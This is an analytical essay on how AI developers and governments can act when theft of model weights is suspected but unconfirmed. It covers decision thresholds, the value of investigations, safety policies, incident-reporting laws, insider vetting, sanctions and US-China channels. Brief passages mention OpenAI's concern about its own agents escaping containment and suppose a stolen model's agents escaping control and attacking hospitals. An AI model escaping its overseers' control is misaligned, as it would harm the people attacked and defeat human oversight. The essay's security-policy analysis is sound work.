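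Jeremie Harris points out that a competent thief wouldn't show off. Hearing nothing should therefore lower an estimate of the chance that the weights were stolen only slightly, if at all, and shouldn't raise it.

Even if silence can't make a developer less confident that its weights were stolen, other evidence might. Complete network records might show that no connection carried enough data to copy a model while it was worth stealing. A defector could also reveal what a state lacked. Vetrov's documents included a list of technology the KGB still wanted, which was good evidence that the KGB hadn't yet obtained it. A similar list from a Chinese agency, with Claude's weights on it, would be much better evidence against a past theft than years of hearing nothing.

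The critic would still be right to complain if somebody lowered d whenever a search found nothing. A developer can guard against this by estimating d before it searches, for example by hiring testers to stage copies of a harmless file as large as its weights. If its monitoring caught 18 out of 20, that would suggest a detection probability of about 90% for thieves who behave like the testers, though with so few trials the true figure could be below 70%. The developer would then have to use that estimate to interpret a year without detected thefts, or explain why a real thief would have behaved differently.

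## How a developer can decide when theft is neither confirmed nor ruled out

A developer that has looked for a theft and found nothing still has to decide what to do. In the earlier example, finding nothing lowered the chance of theft from 20% to about 2.4% if the developer's monitoring was excellent, and to about 15% if it was poor. The developer has no proof in either case, but most of its decisions don't need proof, just as people insure their houses against fire at much lower odds.

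### When a measure is worth its cost

Let C be the cost of a measure, and L the loss it would avert if somebody had stolen the weights. If the chance of theft is p, the measure averts a loss of pL on average. It is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

Suppose a measure costs $20 million and would avert $500 million of losses if the weights have been stolen. It is worth paying for if the chance of theft is above 20 / 500, or 4%. A developer that puts the chance at 15% should pay, because the measure would save $75 million on average, but at 2.4% the average saving is only $12 million, which is less than the measure costs.

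L is only the damage the measure would prevent, which can be much smaller than the total damage from a theft. The developer can't take the copy back, so some harm will follow whatever it does. If a theft would cost $50 billion and the measure would prevent 1% of that, L is $500 million. A developer that mistakenly used the full $50 billion would get a threshold of 0.04% and approve almost any measure.

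### Measures that help either way, and measures that backfire

The simple rule assumes that a measure does nothing, good or bad, if no theft took place. Many measures aren't like that. Let B be the benefit a measure brings whether or not there was a theft, and H the extra harm it does if there wasn't one. The threshold becomes

p > (C + H − B) / (L + H)

The amounts in the next table are invented, in millions of dollars.

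| Measure | C | B | L | H | Take it when the chance of theft is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws that the model could exploit | 20 | 25 | 500 | 0 | Any level, including zero |
| Tracing the stolen copy | 20 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 4% |
| Publicly accusing a rival | 1 | 0 | 50 | 200 | 80% |
| Dismissing employees on suspicion | 10 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 78% |

The first row covers defences against other people's misuse of the model. In November 2026, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it designed to find software flaws and work out how attackers could use them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI had also sent 304 critical findings, with proposed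 patches, to the maintainers of Linux. A patch protects a computer from anyone who would have used the flaw, whether they have a stolen model, a rival model or no model. Vetting customers doesn't stop a thief, who wouldn't apply for access.

Some internal security work belongs in the first row too. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI cut back standing privileges (permissions that employees and programs hold all the time), removed shared services that might be vulnerable and began improving its security logs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI had reasons to do this without suspecting a theft, so it didn't have to estimate p first.

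The last two rows have high thresholds because the harm from being wrong would outweigh the benefit of being right. Even a correct accusation wouldn't recover the weights, and a developer that falsely accuses a rival may face a lawsuit or a diplomatic dispute. People will also take its next accusation less seriously.

### Where the rule strains

People who disagree about the probability of theft can still agree about most measures. In the earlier example of weak monitoring, one person's estimate fell from 5% to 3.6% after no sign of theft appeared, and another's fell from 60% to 51%. They would disagree about the $20 million measure, which has a threshold of 4%, but both would take a measure with a threshold of 1% and reject a public accusation. A security team can therefore work out the threshold first and debate the probability only if members' estimates fall on opposite sides of it.

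Weighing a precaution's cost against its expected benefit is harder when the possible loss is catastrophic. If a stolen model could help somebody start a pandemic, the loss might run to $10 trillion. A $20 million measure that averted a thousandth of that loss would save $10 billion, so it would be worth taking at any chance of theft above 0.2%. But nobody can tell a 0.1% chance of theft from a 0.5% chance. Nearly every precaution would also pass this test, and no company can afford them all. The developer would do better to rank its options by how much loss each one averts per dollar. If they all address the same theft, the ranking doesn't depend on how likely the theft is.

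Other people would also bear much of a catastrophic loss. If the measure would save the developer $500 million and everyone else $5 billion, including their losses lowers the threshold for taking the measure from 4% to about 0.4%. In 2024, RAND expressed a related concern that one security team's unusual view could have consequences far beyond its own company.

The formula also treats reversible and irreversible steps alike. A developer can restart a paused project, but it can't fully retract an accusation or recover logs it has deleted. When new evidence may arrive soon, it is usually better to take the reversible step first, even if the irreversible one looks slightly better on the current estimate.

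### What an investigation is worth

An investigation helps with a decision only if its result could change that decision. Suppose the developer is again considering the $20 million measure and puts the chance of theft at 3%, just below the threshold. Without more information, it would not take the measure. A perfect investigation would have a 3% chance of revealing a theft, and the developer would then spend $20 million to avert $500 million in harm, a gain of $480 million. The investigation is therefore worth up to 3% of $480 million, or $14.4 million.

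A real investigation makes mistakes. Suppose it detects 60% of thefts and reports a theft in 5% of cases where none occurred. The developer acts after a positive result, which raises the chance of theft to 27%, but not after a negative one, which lowers it to 1.3%. On average, detecting thefts gains the developer $8.6 million and false alarms waste about $1 million, so the investigation is worth about $7.7 million.

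The same investigation would not change this decision for a developer that starts at 15%. That developer would take the measure without investigating, and a negative result would lower the chance of theft only to 6.9%, still above the 4% threshold. The investigation would have to find about 78% of thefts before a negative result could change the decision. It might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as finding a security flaw that a future thief could use.

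A planted fingerprint is most useful when the thief sells access to the copy and returns only text. If there is a 15% chance of theft and a 5% chance that a thief would use the copy this way, the fingerprint has a 0.75% chance of being useful. If recognising the copy would avert $100 million of losses, planting the fingerprint is worth $750,000, or less if it might wear off.

Keeping logs longer preserves the chance to investigate later. Suppose an extra year of logs costs $1 million, and there is a 2% chance that somebody will report an old theft that only those logs could confirm. If confirming it would save $100 million, because the developer would learn which route to close, the logs are worth $2 million. A late report is plausible, since Google heard about Linwei Ding 19 months after he began uploading files.

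Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out an ambitious plan to keep central logs of all Anthropic's critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by employees. The company calls this having "eyes on everything". The logs would be very useful if a tip about a theft came late, but they would need good protection because a spy could learn a lot from them.

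### Whether to train a model that nobody can protect

Not training a model is the surest way to prevent its theft. If a planned model would bring $10 billion of benefits and its theft would do $100 billion of harm, training it is worthwhile only when the chance of theft is below 10%. A developer that suspects an earlier model was stolen should raise its estimate of that chance, because the same thief may still have a way in.

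Developers have to make this decision early, because a thief can steal a model that is never released. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of 12 developers, most of which name dangerous capabilities that would call for stronger protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. An internal group of safety leaders advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's management decides.

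Astra was a test of these rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that early evidence of Critical hacking ability, together with the Hugging Face attack, had made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent. Help Net Security reported that a significant number of workloads would stay paused until OpenAI had upgraded their environments. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause shows that a leading developer will delay work for security reasons, although OpenAI seems to have worried more about its own agents escaping than about theft.

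Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties further development of a dangerous model more directly to the protection of its weights. The company can go ahead if the weights have the recommended level of security. For models that people could misuse, the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes that level as RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But the company can also go ahead if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, such as matching the security of similar models elsewhere. If every developer relied on that comparison, they could all pass with equally weak security.

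Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for any model that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Such a model would surely attract more than the standard state operations that SL4 is meant to stop. Anthropic also says the defences should match the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by similar rules. However, it recommends this for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone.

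Anthropic has also decided that some thefts matter less than others. On May 14, 2025, eight days before announcing its ASL-3 protections, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections had to stop. Before that, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters was more likely to lead to this than theft. This is a sensible use of the threshold rule if that estimate is right, but it leaves out the harm a state could do by using a stolen model privately.

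Reaching SL5 might let a developer escape the dilemma, but in 2024 RAND considered that impossible. Some of its experts thought SL3 measures could stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for data centres that aims to preserve researchers' productivity. A written standard makes it easier to define "secure enough to train", but someone still has to build a data centre that meets it.

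### The argument that waiting helps careless rivals

Anthropic's main reason for not promising to stop is that its rivals might continue. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company now commits to delaying a highly capable model only while it has a significant lead, or while it is catching up with competitors who all have strong safeguards. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Google DeepMind warns that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

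A second argument against strict promises is that promising to stop training after a suspected theft would give a developer a reason not to investigate one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one justification for the new policy was that the old one gave Anthropic a similar reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

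Critics answer that a promise is useful because it still binds when it becomes hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic abandoned an earlier commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. One of the main advocates of the change defends it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments, but accepts that the company had let people think they were binding. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the commitments were binding.

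Staying ahead of rivals is a weaker reason to train a better model when the danger is theft than when it is something else, because the thief may be the rival. A developer trying to stay ahead of China gains little if China copies its model the next month. If the model would give a six-month lead, and there is a 50% chance that a rival steals it immediately, the expected lead is only three months.

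The length of the delay also matters. The best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, so a two-week pause to close a security flaw would use up about 7% of the lead. That seems worthwhile to protect the rest. But the worry about careless rivals is a serious objection to waiting years for SL5.

A developer can also influence its rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company's first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. However, matching a pause is much harder for a rival than adopting a similar policy.

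### Whom to tell about a suspicion

The government is usually the best outsider to tell first. An intelligence agency may have a report that means little by itself but fits what the developer has seen, and it can check without alerting the thief. The developer should give its estimate along with the warning. If it reports every suspicion that it puts at 10%, and its estimates are right, nine out of ten reports will concern thefts that never happened. An official who expects that can plan for it, while one who heard "our weights were stolen" nine times would ignore the tenth. (The law may require a report in some cases, which takes the choice away.)

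Telling the staff is riskier, because one of them may be the thief. If Dean is right that 0.5% of the employees with the most sensitive access are leaking to China, a warning to 10 of them has about a 5% chance of reaching a spy, and a warning to 200 has about a 63% chance. In July 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to share unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff with a promise to share them with at least 200 people, partly because some of the contents might be too sensitive. On Dean's assumption, even 200 people would be far too many to tell about a live investigation.

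The developer still needs to hear from the rest of its staff. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them more than one person to report to, and promises to protect them from retaliation. A similar channel for suspected theft would help someone who notices a colleague behaving oddly but doesn't want to accuse anyone openly.

Customers can do little with a vague warning. A bank that hears its AI supplier's weights may have been stolen can't change them as it would change a password. But if the developer thinks a thief could use the model to exploit a particular flaw, it can tell customers about the flaw so they can fix it, without mentioning the theft. If there are signs that somebody also took customers' data, they need to know that regardless of what happened to the weights.

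A developer needs much better evidence to make a public accusation. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in February 2026, it had linked accounts through their internet addresses, request details and infrastructure. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, claimed "high confidence". A developer that only suspects weight theft has no comparable records and no suspect it could responsibly name.

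### Suspicion by nationality

Without a named suspect, managers may be tempted to suspect a whole group. Eleven US senators argued for this kind of suspicion in January 2026, when they urged the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from America's national laboratories. According to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, about 3,200 Chinese nationals were cleared to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to help their country's intelligence services, and that the Energy Department couldn't properly vet so many people.

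The pressure they describe is real, as intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris, but even on pessimistic assumptions, nearly everyone a company excluded would be innocent. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees with sensitive access, and 380 of them are from China, including all five of Dean's hypothetical leakers. Dismissing the group would remove the five leakers and 375 innocent people. The company would also still be vulnerable to someone like John Walker, an American with debts.

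The United States has already tried something similar with the China Initiative, begun during Donald Trump's first term. Prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges, according to Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026). Some academics fear a repeat now that the Pentagon plans to screen the researchers it funds by computer. University representatives say earlier AI-assisted checks led to false conclusions about work with Chinese partners. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that vets people for American security clearances, considers such tools useful for finding patterns but wants human analysts to judge context and intent.

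A ban would also stop a lot of work. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. One researcher at a leading laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at such laboratories come from abroad. If that is right, a permanent rule of this kind would shut most researchers there out of their own company's best models.

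Homeland Security Newswire recommends vetting people according to the risk of what they can reach. For weights, a developer can also reduce the number of people who have access. Some of RAND's experts wanted that number in the low tens, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical. At Dean's rate, 20 people with access would include 0.1 spies on average. The true figure would be higher, because a spy would try hard to become one of the 20. But the company could check all 20 thoroughly, wherever they were born.

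## How governments can act on a theft nobody can confirm

A government can respond to a theft in ways a developer can't, such as by imposing sanctions or sending a message to the thief's government, but it often has to learn of the theft from the developer first. California, New York and the European Union have written rules about reporting serious AI incidents. These rules can't make a developer report a theft it hasn't noticed, and even among thefts that developers notice, the two American laws don't cover most.

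### Which thefts a developer has to report

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The exfiltration of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If Anthropic learned that somebody had copied Claude's weights, but nobody had been hurt, this part of the law wouldn't require a report.

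Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight and that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers risks from how a developer stores a model, so such an attack by a stolen copy might count. The developer's own losses are less likely to count, because a fall in the value of a company's shares isn't damage to property under the law, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

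SB 53 sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a theft that is obviously dangerous but hasn't yet injured anyone.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same injury condition, but the reporting period starts earlier. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after deciding that one has occurred, or after learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has.

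The first version of the New York law would have covered many more thefts. According to the National Law Review, its list of safety incidents included theft of a model's weights and unauthorised access to them, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a model that could help somebody build a weapon would arguably have met that test as soon as the developer discovered it, whereas the amended law lets the developer wait to report the theft until somebody gets hurt.

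Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code sets different reporting deadlines for different kinds of incident. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that has caused a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, or is "reasonably suspected" of having caused one. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* finds that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives developers some leeway.

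### A duty that depends on knowing

All these duties begin when the developer discovers, believes or suspects something. New York's "reasonable belief" standard should help when a developer notices signs of a theft but can't confirm it, such as a large transfer that nobody can explain. It doesn't help when a developer puts the chance of theft at 15% only because its monitoring is poor, since that developer has no particular fact to report.

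The injury condition is another obstacle, because somebody has to connect the injury to the stolen model. Investigators may not be able to tell which model the hackers used, as in the Taiwan attack.

Reporting rules can discourage developers from looking for thefts, because those that look harder find more to report. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation. If admitting a theft would cost a company $500 million in lost business, and the state had a 10% chance of discovering that it had kept quiet, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. Most companies would probably obey the law anyway, and hiding a theft could bring lawsuits from investors. But a company that never looks for thefts breaks no reporting rule, because it doesn't know of any to report.

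California would have trouble catching even a developer that deliberately concealed a theft. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Members of Congress can question companies without a new law, but even truthful answers would cover only the attempts the companies knew about.

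### What required monitoring could add

A government that wants to hear about more thefts has to make developers better at detecting them. The EU code goes furthest in doing this. Developers that sign it agree, under its security appendix (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), to keep a registry of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage, and run intrusion detection on all their networks. A registry like this might have helped OpenAI find its forgotten checkpoint sooner in July 2026.

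The code is weaker on outside checks. It calls for independent security reviews only if a developer's own expertise is inadequate, which leaves some room to decline for a developer that considers its expertise sufficient. New York's original law required an independent audit every year, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped this requirement.

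An outside auditor could find connections that nobody monitors, or stage harmless attempts to copy the weights and count how many the developer catches. A government would then have some basis for deciding how much to trust a developer that reports no thefts.

The next table extends the earlier example, in which an agency's own sources would reveal 30% of thefts and the chance of theft is 20% before anyone considers the lack of any sign of it. The developer's monitoring catches half of all thefts, and one theft in 50 leads to an injury that somebody traces to the stolen model. In the last row, required monitoring raises the share of thefts the developer catches to 80%.

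| What the agency hears about | Chance that it would have heard of a theft | Chance of theft after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts its own sources find | 30% | 14.9% |
| Those, plus thefts with a traced injury | 31% | 14.6% |
| Those its sources find, plus every theft the developer notices | 65% | 8.0% |
| The same, with better monitoring | 86% | 3.4% |

With these invented numbers, a duty to report only injuries would do almost nothing to reveal thefts. Removing that limit would help a great deal, and better monitoring would help further.

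SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Legislators could add a few figures on weight security, such as how many staged thefts the company detected, which developers would report whether or not anyone suspected a real one. The law also requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the originals for five years. A similar rule for access logs would preserve evidence in case a tip about a theft came late. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, which matters because a list of a company's blind spots would be very useful to a thief. For the same reason, hackers might target the office that holds such lists.

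Developers might accept some of these measures. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to support independent assessments and to require developers to secure their systems. A company that already pays for good monitoring has a reason to want its rivals to pay for it too.

### Passing warnings on

On November 20, 2026, the two House committees that looked into Cursor published their report on Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). It has five groups of recommendations. The longest runs about five pages and is headed "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" in the House Homeland Security Committee's copy. A shorter group covers penalties for "illicit extraction".

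The committees had distillation in mind more than weight theft, since their finding about China's progress concerns capabilities "extracted" from American models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists recommendations that mostly wouldn't reveal a hidden copy, such as building an American open-weight alternative, testing Chinese models systematically and barring them from federal contract work. Sharing threat information could help with both problems, because a company needs to know how intruders operate whether they are collecting a model's answers or stealing its weights.

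The White House had similar plans in April, when Kratsios wrote to federal agencies about distillation. Axios reported that the administration intended to give American AI companies intelligence on the campaigns, including their tactics, and help them develop defences. But companies hold most of the evidence of distillation in their own account records, whereas a spy agency may hold the only evidence of a weight theft and may not share it for fear of exposing its source.

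Developers could also warn each other. The administration's AI Action Plan called for a centre for sharing such information. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is attacking American laboratories, and then finds an odd login. If a login like this is three times as likely when such a campaign exists, finding it raises the probability to 25%. Three companies that each found one could raise it to 75% by sharing their findings, although none of them could confirm an attack alone. This assumes that the logins are independent evidence, which they would not be if all three companies had hired the same firm to test their security and its tests had caused the logins.

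Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so they have to be careful about cooperating. A company's lawyers may prefer that it not tell a rival which login to look for, even though doing so seems very different from fixing prices. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

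### Racing for a lead that can be stolen

The usual argument for building powerful AI quickly is that the United States should have it before China does. If China can take American advances whenever it likes, as Coxon claims, that would undermine the argument.

Governments can try to preserve a lead by protecting the weights. Whether this is a better use of time than going faster depends on how likely theft is. Suppose the American lead is six and a half months, and any theft would happen immediately and reduce it to nothing. The United States can carry on as it is, speed up enough to gain two more months, or pause for one month to make security improvements that cut the chance of theft by four-fifths. The table gives the expected lead in months.

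| Choice | Theft 50% likely at first | Theft 10% likely at first |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Speed up | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Pause to improve security | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Somebody who cares only about staying ahead of China should prefer the pause if the chance of theft is above about 40%, and going faster if it is below that. Real security work might take much longer than a month or achieve much less than assumed, and either would raise the threshold.

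The table also covers only the effect on the lead. A faster programme gives a thief a more capable model to steal, and the thief can remove its safeguards. This is the better argument for slowing down because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. It is strongest for models with dangerous abilities that nobody else is close to having.

Such abilities may not stay exclusive for long. The House report says that in September 2026 an American developer found the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. If the comparison is right, a thief who took Mythos in April gained a few months' advantage before anyone could download a similar model. Theft would then be a weaker reason for slowing down, at least for hacking.

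An undetected theft also makes it riskier for one country to slow down alone. If the United States paused, China's capable developers could use a stolen model to speed up their own research, whereas a rival that could only copy American models would have nothing new to copy. An American government that couldn't rule out such a theft would find a long pause hard to justify.

An agreement between two countries to slow AI development would also have to account for hidden copies of stolen models. A stolen model can run on a few dozen chips, which inspectors would struggle to find. Training a better model takes far more hardware, which is harder to hide. An agreement that limited only new training might therefore be enforceable even if one side had secretly kept a stolen model, though that side would benefit more from it.

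Espionage can help an agreement, because each government has to believe that the other is keeping to it. A spy's report that a laboratory has stopped training may reassure a government more than an official promise would. The government only needs to know what its rival is building, but an agent who can find that out may also be able to steal the weights.

### Sanctions on uncertain evidence

The Trump administration's threats against Moonshot show how a government might respond to a suspected weight theft. On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that if foreign models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them", Quartz reports. Kratsios accused Moonshot the next day. Bessent then wrote that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation that amounts to intellectual property theft, according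 to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

Bessent described the offence, but he didn't say how sure the government would have to be that a company had committed it. Unlike a criminal conviction, sanctions don't require a jury to agree. Even after a jury convicts, a judge may overturn the verdict for lack of proof, as happened with Linwei Ding's espionage counts.

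There is fairly good evidence that Moonshot used distillation, but no public evidence that it stole weights. Sanctioning a company for holding stolen weights would require evidence for several separate claims. Suppose American intelligence is 70% sure that a Chinese agency stole a model, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the agency would then have given a particular company the copy. The chance that the company has it is then only 35%. Officials who heard "70%" in a briefing could easily forget the 50%.

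Governments could also respond to the wrong cause. If a company's new model is good because of distillation, American developers need to find the accounts used to distill their models. If it is good because the company obtained banned chips, the remedy is to enforce export controls better. If an intelligence agency has the weights and the company doesn't, sanctions on the company won't affect the thief. And if the company's engineers had good ideas, sanctions may hurt the company without making its next model worse.

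Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a threat works only if guilty companies are more likely to be punished than innocent ones. Moonshot was seeking a valuation of up to $50 billion before a planned listing in Hong Kong, so it had a lot to lose. Suppose sanctions would cost a company like this $10 billion. If the government punishes 30% of thieves and no innocent companies, stealing carries an expected penalty of $3 billion. But if it also punishes 20% of innocent companies whose models improve suspiciously fast, stealing adds only $1 billion to the expected penalty.

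One argument for acting before the proof is complete is that proof may never come if the thief keeps the copy private. If a government always waits for it, careful thieves can expect to go unpunished. Another is that a slow investigation could finish after the harm is done. The government can partly address both problems by starting with steps it can reverse, such as closer checks on chip exports, and saving broad sanctions for when it has stronger evidence.

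A government can also test the claim before acting on it, where a test is possible. Before imposing sanctions on Moonshot for weight theft, for example, the government could ask Anthropic to compare K3's published weights with Claude's and have a neutral examiner check the result.

Public accusations make it harder to wait for tests. Quartz, citing Reuters, reports that the State Department told embassies worldwide in April to draw attention to intellectual property theft by Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot. After that, admitting that K3 was mostly Moonshot's own work would have embarrassed the administration. It had called ordinary distillation a legitimate part of open AI development, which would have made the admission somewhat easier.

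### Raising a suspected theft with China

In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. An American official could use it to raise a suspected theft privately, which would avoid a public dispute like the one that followed the accusation against Moonshot.

Asking China about a suspected theft probably wouldn't get far. China could deny it without consequence, whether or not it had happened. A vague claim would be easy to dismiss, while a specific one could help China find the informant or fix the lapse that exposed the theft. By asking, the United States would also reveal to the thief that it suspected something and perhaps couldn't prove it. If the claim were wrong, China might take the next message less seriously, even if that message concerned an attack in progress.

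The channel seems better suited to discussing what a stolen model does than where it came from. Suppose AI agents that seemed to run on a stolen copy of Claude were breaking into American hospitals from computers in China. The American side could report the attacks, identify the computers and ask China to shut them down. It could leave out its suspicion about the weights, since China could act without admitting anything. China's response might also be informative, because an agency that had lost control of its own AI agents would have good reason to stop them quickly.

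A warning in the other direction would be harder to arrange. If a Chinese agency's stolen copy escaped its control, the agency would know before anyone else, but reporting the danger could mean confessing to the theft. The two governments could agree in advance not to use emergency warnings as grounds for sanctions. Airlines and regulators have similar arrangements for pilots who report their own mistakes. This would let some thieves go unpunished, but it might be worth having if it gave the United States a few hours' notice of an attack.
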